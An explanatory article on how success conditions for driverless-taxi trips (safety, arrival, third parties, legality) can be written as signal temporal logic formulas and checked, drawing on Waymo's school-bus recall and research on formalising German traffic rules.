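# Specifying and verifying success criteria for autonomous vehicle behaviour

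## The four conditions of a successful trip

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving on all or part of a trip. By December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was offering hundreds of thousands of rides a week in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Phoenix and Atlanta, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The European Union has had rules for approving driverless vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and UN News (2026) reported that a United Nations regulation followed.

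Specification means writing down what a system should do, and verification means finding out whether it does. Both are harder than they look for a car, because a good trip has to meet several requirements at once and no single person or body sets them all.

### One trip, four conditions

In a hypothetical trip, a driverless taxi must carry a passenger 9 km across a city. The operator has promised through its app that the taxi will arrive within 25 minutes, which requires an average speed of about 22 km/h, including stops. On the way, the taxi comes up to a school bus stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Later, an ambulance approaches from behind with its siren on. Near the end, a delivery van is stopped in the taxi's lane. The local traffic code requires drivers to wait for the bus, pull over to the edge of the road and stop for the ambulance, and stay on their own side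 of the solid line beside the van.

The trip succeeds only if it meets four success conditions together:

- Nobody gets hurt, inside the taxi or outside it (the safety condition).
- The passenger reaches the destination within the promised 25 minutes (the arrival condition).
- The taxi does not harm or obstruct third parties, meaning anyone whom the trip affects and who is not in the vehicle (the third-party condition).
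- The taxi obeys the law from start to finish (the legal condition).

A pedestrian's broken leg would breach both the safety condition and the third-party condition. The simplest way to separate them is to count every physical injury under safety and other harms, such as a scraped parked car or a delayed ambulance, under the third-party condition.

None of the four conditions follows from the other three. A taxi that never leaves its parking bay hurts nobody, obstructs nobody and breaks no law, but it fails to take its passenger to the destination. The trip fails in the same way, though less severely, if the taxi waits for the bus, makes room for the ambulance, and then stays behind the van until the driver has finished unloading because the line beside it is solid, so that the passenger arrives after 34 minutes.

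Safety can also be the only condition that fails. The taxi keeps every rule and gets the passenger to her destination in 24 minutes, but it detects the van late and brakes so hard that she strains her neck.

The third-party condition is easy to overlook, because a car can breach it by stopping. Suppose an ambulance approaches an autonomous taxi. The taxi pulls over and stops, as the traffic code prescribes, but it does so opposite a parked lorry, leaving the ambulance too little room and delaying it by forty seconds. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, cite automated vehicles that blocked emergency responders to show that stopping is not always the safe choice.

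The last condition is that the trip is legal. The taxi would break only this condition if it rolled past the bus's extended arm at walking pace with no child near, the bus lost no time and the passenger arrived early. CBS News noted that all 50 American states require drivers to stop in this situation. Similar incidents have happened many times, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could drive them past a stopped bus. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reproduces part of the recall documents, in which Waymo traced the error to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could classify the car itself as an obstacle to the bus and make it drive on. Waymo knew of no resulting collisions. The software wrongly put the third-party condition ahead of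 the legal one.

A trip that breaks traffic law fails the legal condition even if it causes no harm, so the pass at walking pace is a failure whatever its outcome. Infractions are also sensible evidence about safety, and *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), a framework from the RAND Corporation, uses them that way. It classes them as a leading measure, meaning a behaviour that correlates with harm and happens often enough to count early. Crashes and injuries, which are the harm itself, are lagging measures.

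### Traces, properties and monitors

Checking the conditions requires a record of the trip. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009), a paper on the theory of computer security, models each run of a system as a trace, which is a sequence of states. For the taxi, the trace is the time-stamped history of the vehicle and everything around it: positions, speeds, the colour of each traffic light, the angle of the bus's stop arm. At ten states a second, the trace of a 25-minute trip contains 15,000 states.

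A property is a condition that a given trace either satisfies or violates, such as "the taxi stood still while the bus's arm was out". Each of the four success conditions is also a property once someone defines its terms precisely. One way to do this is with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating requirements on measured quantities over time.

Some properties rule out a bad event, and others require a good one. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual combination for a vehicle as "reach-avoid", which means getting from A to B without hitting anything on the way. The safety, third-party and legal conditions mostly rule things out, which is why the taxi in its parking bay satisfies them. The arrival condition requires something to happen, and its deadline makes a breach provable. If the operator had promised only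 that the passenger would arrive eventually, no finite record could prove a breach, since a taxi that has not arrived may still arrive. With a limit of 25 minutes, a record of the first 25 minutes is enough to show whether the condition was met.

A monitor is a program that reads a trace, during the trip or after it, and reports whether a property holds. As Sogokon and colleagues remark, a driving examiner does the same job by eye, applying a personal interpretation of the Highway Code. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a monitor that detects weakening brakes. Because a monitor only reports, it cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier from now on, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop.

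A monitor in the taxi reads only the onboard trace, the part of the full trace that the vehicle's own sensors, maps and messages record. In 2025 a Waymo car drove around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said that the car had approached from an angle at which the flashing lights and the stop sign were not visible. If that is right, the stop signal was in the full trace but missing from the onboard trace, at least during the approach.

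An ADS is meant to operate only within its operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its manufacturer designed it. Under the European Commission's regulation, the manufacturer sets the limits of this domain, and a vehicle that reaches them must stop in a way that minimises risk. If fog lies outside the taxi's domain and comes down at the sixth kilometre, the correct behaviour is to stop, even though this will make the passenger late.

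### One trip and a whole fleet

An operator might instead promise that 95 per cent of its rides arrive on time. This is a rate property, a condition on how often something happens across many trips, so no single trip can satisfy or violate it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a computer service's response time. Requiring the mean response time in each run to be below one second sets a property of individual runs, because each run can be checked alone. If the limit applies to the mean over all runs, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how slow the others were. Checking a promise of "the shortest possible route" similarly requires comparing the taxi's trace with other possible traces, because one trace shows only the route the taxi took.

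Safety targets are often set for a whole fleet. Leahy and colleagues give the example of at most one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. At 25 minutes a trip, that is about one accident in 2.4 million trips, so one trip without an accident is almost no evidence that the fleet meets the limit. Collecting enough data would mean running unverified vehicles on public roads for a long time. Leahy and colleagues therefore argue that engineers must refine fleet targets into requirements that a single run can meet or miss. They say that how to verify that such a refinement is correct and complete still needs research.

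Inferring a trip's success from the fleet's is no easier. A fleet that meets its accident target can still have trips on which people got hurt, and a court judging one of those trips would decide guilt on the facts of the case, not the fleet's accident rate. As Koopman and Widen point out, saving 1,000 lives does not excuse a homicide.

### Who sets the conditions

The passenger and the operator agree on the arrival condition. The European Commission's regulation does not cover this condition, including punctuality, because its definition of the driving task excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), defines a trip for automated valet parking as running from the opening checks until the system switches off. It requires the approval authority to set pass and fail criteria, but those criteria concern safety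 rather than arrival.

Legislatures write the legal condition for human readers. A rule like "Stop for the arm" is fairly easy to turn into a check, but the duty to take reasonable care is harder because what counts as reasonable depends on social norms that may change. Somebody has to choose an interpretation before a program can apply it.

Regulators set the safety condition, usually in general terms, and leave much to the manufacturer. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft UN technical regulation, quotes the rule that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and adds that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer defines both the operational design domain and the acceptance criteria for the risk that remains. An authority assesses the result, but a manufacturer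 that leaves snow out of the domain has to show only that the car recognises snow and stops.

Third parties have no contract to protect their interests, so they depend on regulators to do it. The EU rules require the ADS to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic and forbid it to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below the lives of those inside. Deciding how much delay counts as disruption takes judgement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance on "unreasonable disruption" that the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 for a draft UN regulation. Under the proposal, a car may slow for traffic lights or wait at an unprotected turn even if the drivers around it must adapt their speed. On that reading, the drivers who queue behind the taxi at the school bus have no valid complaint, though the ambulance crew does.

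Third parties can also pressure the operator directly. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to halt operations from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company fixed the school-bus fault, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

### Why "safer than a human driver" does not cover all four

The UN regulation requires automated driving to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reported. The comparison is appealing because everyone on the road gains if a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would. Koopman and Widen cite a well-known 2017 argument by Kalra and Groves that driving even 10 per cent better than humans is reason enough to deploy.

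However, the comparison is usually a rate property about injuries or deaths, so it bears on only one of the four conditions and can't show whether a particular trip succeeded. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. That figure can be accurate, but a low injury rate does not make the pass lawful or show whether the ambulance got through.

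An average can mislead even when safety is the only concern. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but all the people it kills are children getting on or off school buses. They imagine another that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers but is never at fault. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are counted and in what conditions. An average that includes drunk drivers, snow and twelve-year-old cars makes a new vehicle on empty streets in fair weather look better than it should. Koopman and Widen conclude that beating human drivers is necessary but not sufficient. The example trip supports this, because a taxi from the safest fleet in the country can still pass the bus illegally or deliver its passenger late.

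### Past trips and future trips

Outcome evaluation means judging whether completed trips met the success conditions. Design-time achievement means building the vehicle so that future trips will meet them, with evidence that engineers gather beforehand. An evaluator of a finished trip has one trace to judge, and a video may be enough to show that a car passed a bus illegally. The designer has to deal with buses at other angles, in other light and on other streets. Waymo's school-bus repair shows the difference. The company said that it had completed the software remedy in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, later opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations had happened after that date. Waymo replied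 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Evidence about future trips comes from mathematical proof, simulation, track tests and safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Fleet records and incident investigations provide evidence about past trips. These sources cover some of the four conditions better than others. For example, a crash database doesn't record late passengers, and the ambulance's forty-second delay may not appear in any record.

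## Writing the conditions as checkable formulas

Someone must state a condition precisely before this evidence can show whether a trip met it. "The taxi made way for the ambulance" doesn't specify how much room the taxi made or how soon. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, requires the writer to specify both. *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research that applies such logics to road rules.

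### Signals, operators and margins

A signal is a quantity with a value at every moment of the trip, such as the taxi's speed or its distance from the van. A predicate compares a signal with a number, for example "speed < 0.5 m/s", and is true or false at each moment. The ordinary connectives (and, or, not, if-then) combine predicates, and three temporal operators extend them over time:

- *Always* P: P is true at every moment of the stated period.
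- *Eventually within 10 s* P: P is true at one or more moments in the next ten seconds.
- P *until* Q: Q becomes true at some moment, and P is true at every moment before it.

The operators "eventually" and "always" can both be defined using "until". *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definitions, in which "eventually Q" means "true until Q" and "always P" means that "not P" never happens.

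STL shares its operators with two older logics, linear temporal logic and metric temporal logic. Linear temporal logic has no clock, so it can express that a car stops before it turns but not that it stops for three seconds. Metric temporal logic adds durations but works on statements that are already true or false. STL works on the measured numbers, so it can also give the margin by which a condition is met or missed.

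That margin is the formula's robustness. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, a negative value means that the trace violates it, and the size shows by how much. The calculation starts with single predicates. At any moment, the robustness of "gap > 1 m" is the gap minus one metre. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the minimum of its parts, and "or" takes the maximum. "Always" is a long "and", and "eventually" is a long "or", which gives, for robustness ρ and moments t in the stated period:

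$$\rho(\text{always } P) = \min_t \rho(P,t) \qquad \rho(\text{eventually } P) = \max_t \rho(P,t)$$

$$\rho(P \text{ until } Q) = \max_t \min\Big(\rho(Q,t),\ \min_{s<t}\rho(P,s)\Big)$$

For "P until Q", the calculation considers each moment at which Q might end the wait and takes the smaller of Q's margin at that moment and P's lowest margin before it. The result is the largest of these values.

Suppose the taxi is doing 10 m/s (36 km/h) when it starts to brake for the delivery van.

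| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the van (m) | 21.2 | 12.45 | 6.2 | 2.45 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap minus 1 m | 20.2 | 11.45 | 5.2 | 1.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 m/s minus speed | −9.5 | −7.0 | −4.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robustness of "always (gap > 1 m)" is the lowest value in the fourth row, 0.2 m, so the taxi kept the required distance with 20 cm to spare. The robustness of "eventually within 5 s (speed < 0.5 m/s)" is the highest value in the last row, 0.5 m/s. If the deadline were 3 s, only the first four columns would count and the robustness would be −2.0 m/s, a violation.

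Such margins are useful where a legal requirement is a matter of degree. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, gives the example of a duty to keep a "sufficient" distance.

The units affect the size of this number but not its sign. Joining the two five-second formulas with "and" gives min(0.2, 0.5) = 0.2, which compares metres with metres per second. If the gap were in centimetres, the result would be 0.5. Engineers therefore have to put the signals on a common scale before they compare margins. The result also depends on how often the signals are sampled. With one row per second, the taxi covers almost nine metres between the first two rows, and the table would not show a pedestrian who stepped out and back in that time.

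### Four formulas for the example trip

Each condition of the example trip now needs signals and thresholds. The numbers below are illustrative, except for the promised 25 minutes.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety | always (gap to the nearest road user or obstacle > 0 m) |
| Arrival | eventually within 25 min (distance left < 10 m) |
| Third parties | always (if an ambulance with its siren on is close behind, then eventually within 10 s (free width beside the taxi > 3 m)) |
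| Law | always (if the taxi is at the stopping point for the bus and the arm is out, then (speed < 0.1 m/s until the arm is in)) |

The safety formula rules out contact, but not every injury. If the taxi brakes so hard that the passenger strains her neck, the formula still holds because the gap never reaches zero. To catch that case, the engineer has to add a limit on braking and decide where to set it.

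The trip that took 34 minutes violates the arrival formula, but the formula's robustness is a distance. If the taxi still had 1,500 m to go when the 25 minutes ran out, the robustness is −1,490 m. This value doesn't give the nine-minute delay, which matters more to the passenger.

For the ambulance, whether the taxi passes depends on which signal the formula uses. An engineer might copy the traffic code and write "eventually within 10 s (taxi at the edge of the road and speed < 0.1 m/s)". The taxi that pulled over opposite a parked lorry satisfies this formula even though the ambulance loses forty seconds. It would fail a formula based on free width. The version in the table still allows a taxi to make room, block the way again and reopen it a few seconds later. Replacing the last part with "eventually within 10 s (free width > 3 m until the ambulance has passed)" prevents this.

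The bus formula covers only one rule out of a whole traffic code, and its wording shows how much can depend on an operator. "Stop at the bus" might become:

eventually (arm out and taxi short of the bus and speed < 0.1 m/s)

Suppose the arm stays out for 20 seconds after the taxi arrives, and the taxi stands still for three seconds before rolling past the arm at walking pace. It satisfies "stop at the bus", because one moment of standstill is enough whatever it does later, but it violates "stay stopped until the arm is in" as soon as it moves off. A taxi can also satisfy the second formula and fail the first. If it detects the bus from far away, slows down and reaches it just after the arm has folded in, it fails "stop at the bus" because it never stands still, even though this is exactly the driving the law is meant to produce.

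### What an unfinished trip can prove

In formal verification, a safety property is one for which every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. The term covers more than the safety condition of the example trip. For instance, "never cross the solid line" is a safety property even on a road where crossing would hurt nobody. A liveness property is one that no finite trace can refute, because every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

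"Always (gap > 0 m)" is a safety property. A monitor can report a violation at the first contact, but it can't report success until the trip is over. "Eventually (distance left < 10 m)" is a liveness property, so a monitor can report success but never failure. The operator's 25-minute deadline turns it into a safety property, and the ten-second limit does the same for the ambulance formula.

"Until" contains both kinds. "Speed < 0.1 m/s until the arm is in" requires the taxi to stay still while the arm is out, which a trace can refute, and the arm to fold in eventually, which no finite trace can refute. The bus driver controls the second part. If the bus breaks down with its arm out and the taxi correctly waits behind it until the recording ends, the formula is false. Logicians have a weaker "until" that also accepts a trace in which P stays true to the end and Q never happens, and a rule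 for the taxi should use it.

Recordings end, so the formulas need a convention for events that have not yet been recorded. Tulcan and colleagues define their operators on finite traces, so "eventually" is false if the event has not happened by the last recorded moment. This is correct for a finished trip, but if the data logger failed in the twentieth minute, the passenger would be counted as late even if they arrived on time.

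### From a German statute to a formula

An operator can decide what to promise about arrival times, but it cannot change traffic law. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich translated rules for German motorways into metric temporal logic. They first extracted the rules from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, defined the predicates they needed, and combined these into formulas.

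Section 4(1) of the StVO shows what the steps involve. It requires drivers, as a rule, to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. It also forbids the driver in front to brake hard without a compelling reason. Maierhofer and colleagues split this paragraph into two rules. In words, the formula for the first is:

always (if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and it did not start to cut in during the last 3 s, then the gap > the safe distance)

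The clause about cutting in is an exception. When another driver cuts in, the gap shrinks through no fault of the car behind, so the formula allows that car three seconds to restore it. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) also puts exceptions in the "if" part of a rule. It distinguishes codifying a rule, which gives it a logical form, from concretising it, which fixes what its predicates mean. The formula above is codified, but a program can't check it until someone defines "safe distance".

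The definition comes from the physics of braking. If the car behind has speed $v_k$, maximum braking $a_k$ and reaction time $t_d$, and the vehicle ahead has speed $v_p$ and maximum braking $a_p$, then

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_k^2}{2a_k} - \frac{v_p^2}{2a_p} + v_k t_d$$

The first term is the braking distance of the car behind, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car behind travels before it reacts. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead, with a reaction time of 0.3 s. If both travel at 108 km/h (30 m/s), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 m. If the car behind travels at 126 km/h and the vehicle ahead at 90 km/h, the safe distance rises to about 42 m.

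Those assumptions suit a machine with quick reactions and excellent brakes. With a reaction time of one second, the minimum following distance rises from 11 m to 32 m. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that sets the distance in metres at half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 m at the same speed. The logical form is the same in all three cases, but a car following at 40 m passes the first two tests and fails the third.

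The second half of the paragraph required a definition of "without a compelling reason". In the formula, braking is unnecessary if it is harder than 2 m/s² and no vehicle is ahead in the lane. If a vehicle is ahead at a safe distance, braking is unnecessary when it exceeds that vehicle's braking by more than 2 m/s². The formula covers only vehicles, which makes sense on a motorway. In a city, the same formula would classify hard braking for a child in the road as unnecessary.

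In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff extended the method to intersections, where much of the law requires drivers not to endanger others. They used the StVO, a legal commentary and court decisions to break that requirement into measurable tests. The first three rows below come from the motorway rules and the last two from the intersection rules.

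| Legal idea | What the formula checks |
|---|---|
| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed that the limits and conditions allow |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "only slightly higher speed" | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing for 3 s with the stop line less than 1 m ahead |
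| Not endangering another vehicle at an intersection | Not making it brake; at least 1 s before it reaches the shared area; at least 0.5 s after it has left |

Both papers list these thresholds as parameters that the user sets. Some of them replace a legal question with a simpler physical one. A court may ask whether one car caused another to brake. The intersection formula instead checks whether the first car is in the shared area, no more than 15 m ahead of the second, while the second decelerates at 1 m/s² or more. A driver who slows at that moment to look for a house number therefore counts as endangered.

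### Testing the formulas on recorded traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicle recordings against their motorway rules. Each recording was several seconds long, and most came from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. On highD, 62.92 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 77.92 per cent kept to the speed rule and 94.93 per cent never braked unnecessarily. Only 36.56 per cent obeyed every rule tested.

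These figures could mean that many drivers follow too closely and drive too fast, or that the formulas are stricter than the law as courts apply it. It is unclear which, because the recordings include no legal verdicts to compare with. Every vehicle complied with the rules on stopping, turning round and forming an emergency lane, but this is weak evidence that drivers obey them, because the situations in which drivers break those rules did not occur in the recordings. An "if-then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a rule about congestion counts as satisfied on an empty road.

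The intersection rules were tested in a similar way on recordings from two German junctions with traffic signs. Almost all drivers gave way correctly. About 90 per cent of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, which the researchers consider low because most vehicles never passed a stop sign and so satisfied the rule automatically. Those that broke it rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line. In simulated traffic with randomly behaving vehicles, about 18 per cent broke the traffic-light rule, mostly by stopping slightly too late. The researchers also built scenarios by hand for situations that the recordings might not contain.

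This is good evidence that a program can apply the formulas to real traffic and that the violations it finds are recognisable, but weaker evidence that a judge would agree with the verdicts. The intersection rules also leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police signals, and they assume a clear view of the junction, so the example taxi would need new rules for the school bus and the ambulance.

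Another German project wrote each rule twice to handle words that are hard to reduce to a single threshold. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how a vehicle manufacturer, a law firm and the software company BTC Embedded Systems helped to formalise 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. One version of each rule detects only certain compliance, and the other detects only certain violation. For the ambulance, a free width above 3.5 m might count as certainly enough and one below 2.5 m as certainly too little. A trace in between satisfies neither version, so a person has to judge it. The project tried out some of its rules on simulated traffic.

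### The Digital Highway Code

A regulator could in principle publish a whole code of driving rules written as formulas, so that every manufacturer faced the same test. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, credit the developer FiveAI with proposing a "Digital Highway Code", a detailed and measurable specification of good driving across many situations.

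Myers and Saigol considered the idea powerful but thought it needed substantial development before anyone could rely on it. They chose to write pass and fail criteria for each test scenario, so that an engineer has to consider only what is relevant to that scenario. They accept "never cause a collision" as a fixed rule, where a single breach fails the vehicle. But they argue against fixed rules for leaving reasonable safety margins and being considerate to other road users, because a good driver sometimes gives up a little of one to gain something else. For these requirements, they score how serious each lapse is and judge the scores over many tests. In the example trip, this would make part of the third-party condition a rate property.

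In *Towards a Digital Highway Code*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) began building a digital version of the UK Highway Code by modelling rules 170 and 171, on entering road junctions, as timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states, with clocks and conditions on the moves between states. Under rule 171, a driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. In the model, the car moves from "away from the junction" to "at the junction", and can move to "on the junction" only after it has recognised the sign and the line and found a gap.

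The model doesn't specify the size of a safe gap, because that depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. The German intersection formula requires the car to stand still for three seconds, whereas rule 171 gives no duration. Alves and Schwammberger describe their work as an early stage and list problems a complete code would have to solve. A car needs some way to proceed when a traffic light is broken or graffiti covers a sign, or it may wait forever. Rules can also contradict each other. For example, one forbids passing a red light, and another allows a right turn on red where there is a green arrow. Alves and Schwammberger plan to find such conflicts by running the automata together in a model checker, a program that searches every combination of states a model can reach.

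### Formulas about space and about the next few seconds

In STL, someone has to turn every spatial relation into a number before the formula can use it. Tulcan and colleagues' 2026 logic for motorway driving builds space into the logic itself. It divides the road into a grid of cells and adds names for the positions of vehicles, along with operators that move the point of view one cell forward, back, left or right. "Always, from the taxi's position, the cell in front does not contain the van" is a complete formula. Because the grid has finitely many cells, a model checker can search through possible manoeuvres. Tulcan and colleagues report that their improved algorithms run exponentially faster than their basic one on scenarios such as following and overtaking. The grid loses precision, however, because each cell is either free or occupied, so it would not record the 20 cm that the taxi had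 to spare behind the van. The researchers intend the logic for high-level planning and for generating test cases before the drive, and leave exact distances to later stages.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) checks a rule against forecasts of the near future instead of recordings. The software starts from one snapshot of the traffic, forecasts what will happen for each choice open to the car, and checks the rule separately on each forecast. The rule in the case study requires the car to be at least two seconds from colliding with the vehicle in front.

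In that case study, a car travelling at 5 m/s is 6.5 m from the end of its lane and has to continue into a left or a right lane. Each of those lanes has a vehicle 2 m into it, moving at 5 m/s on the left and 2 m/s on the right. All three vehicles are 3 m long. If the car goes right, it closes a 5.5 m bumper-to-bumper gap at 3 m/s and would collide after about 1.8 s, which violates the rule. If it goes left, the gap stays constant and the rule holds. If the car first slows to 2 m/s, it does not reach either lane within two seconds, and the rule is no longer violated.

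A single check took about 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 surrounding vehicles. MakSafe also avoids the sampling problem, because it computes the whole stretch of road that a car will cover instead of its position at regular intervals. Its forecast assumes that each surrounding vehicle keeps its current acceleration, and does not consider sudden braking or lane changes by other drivers. The model also excludes curved roads. A "safe" verdict therefore holds only if the other vehicles move as forecast, whereas an STL verdict on a finished trip is based on what they did.

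### Translation by language models

Writing rules by hand is slow. Manas and colleagues call encoding the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction "daunting", and the encoded rules must be updated as laws change. A large language model could work directly from the statute, which would also help a car that crosses a border. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system by Cai and colleagues in which one module retrieves the relevant law and a language model interprets it. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the model infers that the car should stop.

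That conclusion is correct, but it repeats the ambiguous instruction from the example trip. "Stop" could describe either a taxi that halts for three seconds or one that waits for the arm. A translation can sound right and still leave out the "until", so a useful test would run the resulting formula on traces that a lawyer has already judged, including some that differ only in such details.

Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules, misread exceptions or reach inconsistent conclusions. They report no measured error rate for translating traffic law, so the size of the problem is unclear, and newer models may do better or worse than those of 2025. They describe a safer alternative in which legal experts interpret each rule and write it in a restricted form of English, and an ordinary program compiles it into metric temporal logic. The same sentence then always produces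 the same formula. An expert can still misstate the law, but other experts can find the mistake by reading the sentence.

### Whether law can be formalised at all

A more basic objection is that the general terms of law get their meaning when someone applies them to a case, and no list of thresholds made in advance can replace that interpretation. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing while a pedestrian wants to cross the road just outside the marked area. It can be reasonable to assume that an adult will wait, but a child may believe that she has right of way and walk out. The markings are the same in both cases, so a formula that refers only to them treats the two alike. Adding a predicate for children would address this case, but not others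 that nobody foresaw.

Maierhofer and colleagues reply that much of the vagueness arises because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, so legislators avoid precise numbers that nobody could prove afterwards. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so a program can evaluate the rules precisely, though the formulas still allow for a small measurement error when testing whether a vehicle is standing still. Precise measurement works well for following distance, where the aim of the rule is clear and only the measurement was missing. It does not help with the child at the crossing, where the difficulty is deciding what it is reasonable to expect of her.

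Another reply is to define "reasonable" by what drivers do. Manas and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. Courts also consider normal behaviour when they judge reasonableness. But normal behaviour is not always lawful. More than a third of the recorded motorway vehicles failed the safe-distance rule, so a threshold fitted to them would classify tailgating as legal.

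The most convincing reply is that a car has to do something at the crossing whether or not anyone has formalised the law. If the developers write no rule, their interpretation is hidden in the software. Salem and colleagues stress how much interpretation developers have to do, but still want them to specify rules, with each assumption recorded and linked to its legal source so that others can find the cases where it fails. On this view, a formula is one stated reading of the law, which a court may reject. The objection does refute the stronger claim that satisfying the formulas is the same as obeying the law.

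Manas and Paschke, whose method the survey also covers, write a base rule and then add layers of exceptions to it. Their base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows it to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The van in the example trip has stopped for unloading, not stalled, and the local code requires the taxi to stay on its own side. An engineer who stretched the exception to cover the van would be changing the law rather than formalising it. Without the exception, if the delivery takes long enough, no manoeuvre satisfies both the legal formula and the arrival formula. A monitor can report which formula failed, but the taxi needs a priority order, such as a rulebook, to choose between them.

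## Ranking outcomes when the conditions conflict

When the taxi reaches the delivery van, the van's driver is still unloading. The taxi can wait, which makes the passenger nine minutes late. It can cross the solid line and pass the van with 1 m of clearance. Or it can stay on its own side of the line and pass with 30 cm of clearance, although its rules require 1 m. The table gives each choice an illustrative violation score for each rule. The score measures how badly the outcome breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance.

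| Choice | Clearance shortfall (m) | Time over the line (s) | Lateness (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Cross | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Squeeze | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

All of the choices avoid a collision, but none scores zero throughout, so the trip fails whatever the taxi does. The engineers need a way to decide which failure is least bad.

### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each violation score by a weight and adds up the results. For an outcome $x$, with violation scores $r_i(x)$ and weights $w_i$:

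$$\text{cost}(x) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x)$$

Suppose an engineer assigns 10 penalty points per metre of missing clearance, 2 per second over the line and 1 per minute of lateness. Squeezing past scores 7, crossing scores 8 and waiting scores 9, so the taxi squeezes past. If the engineer doubles the clearance penalty, squeezing past scores 14 and the taxi crosses the line. If the line penalty then rises from 2 to 3, crossing scores 12 and the taxi waits. All three sets of weights look reasonable, but each leads to a different choice.

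Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misinterpret and take a lot of tuning. They also point out that, mathematically, some sensible compromises can never win, whatever the weights. Suppose the taxi could wait five minutes for the van driver to fold in a ramp and then pass 0.4 m too close. No other choice that obeys the line is better on both clearance and lateness. But no weights make this compromise win. For it to beat waiting, a metre of missing clearance must count for less than 10 minutes of lateness, and for it to beat squeezing past at once, a metre must count for more than about 17 minutes.

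### Scores that multiply serious failures

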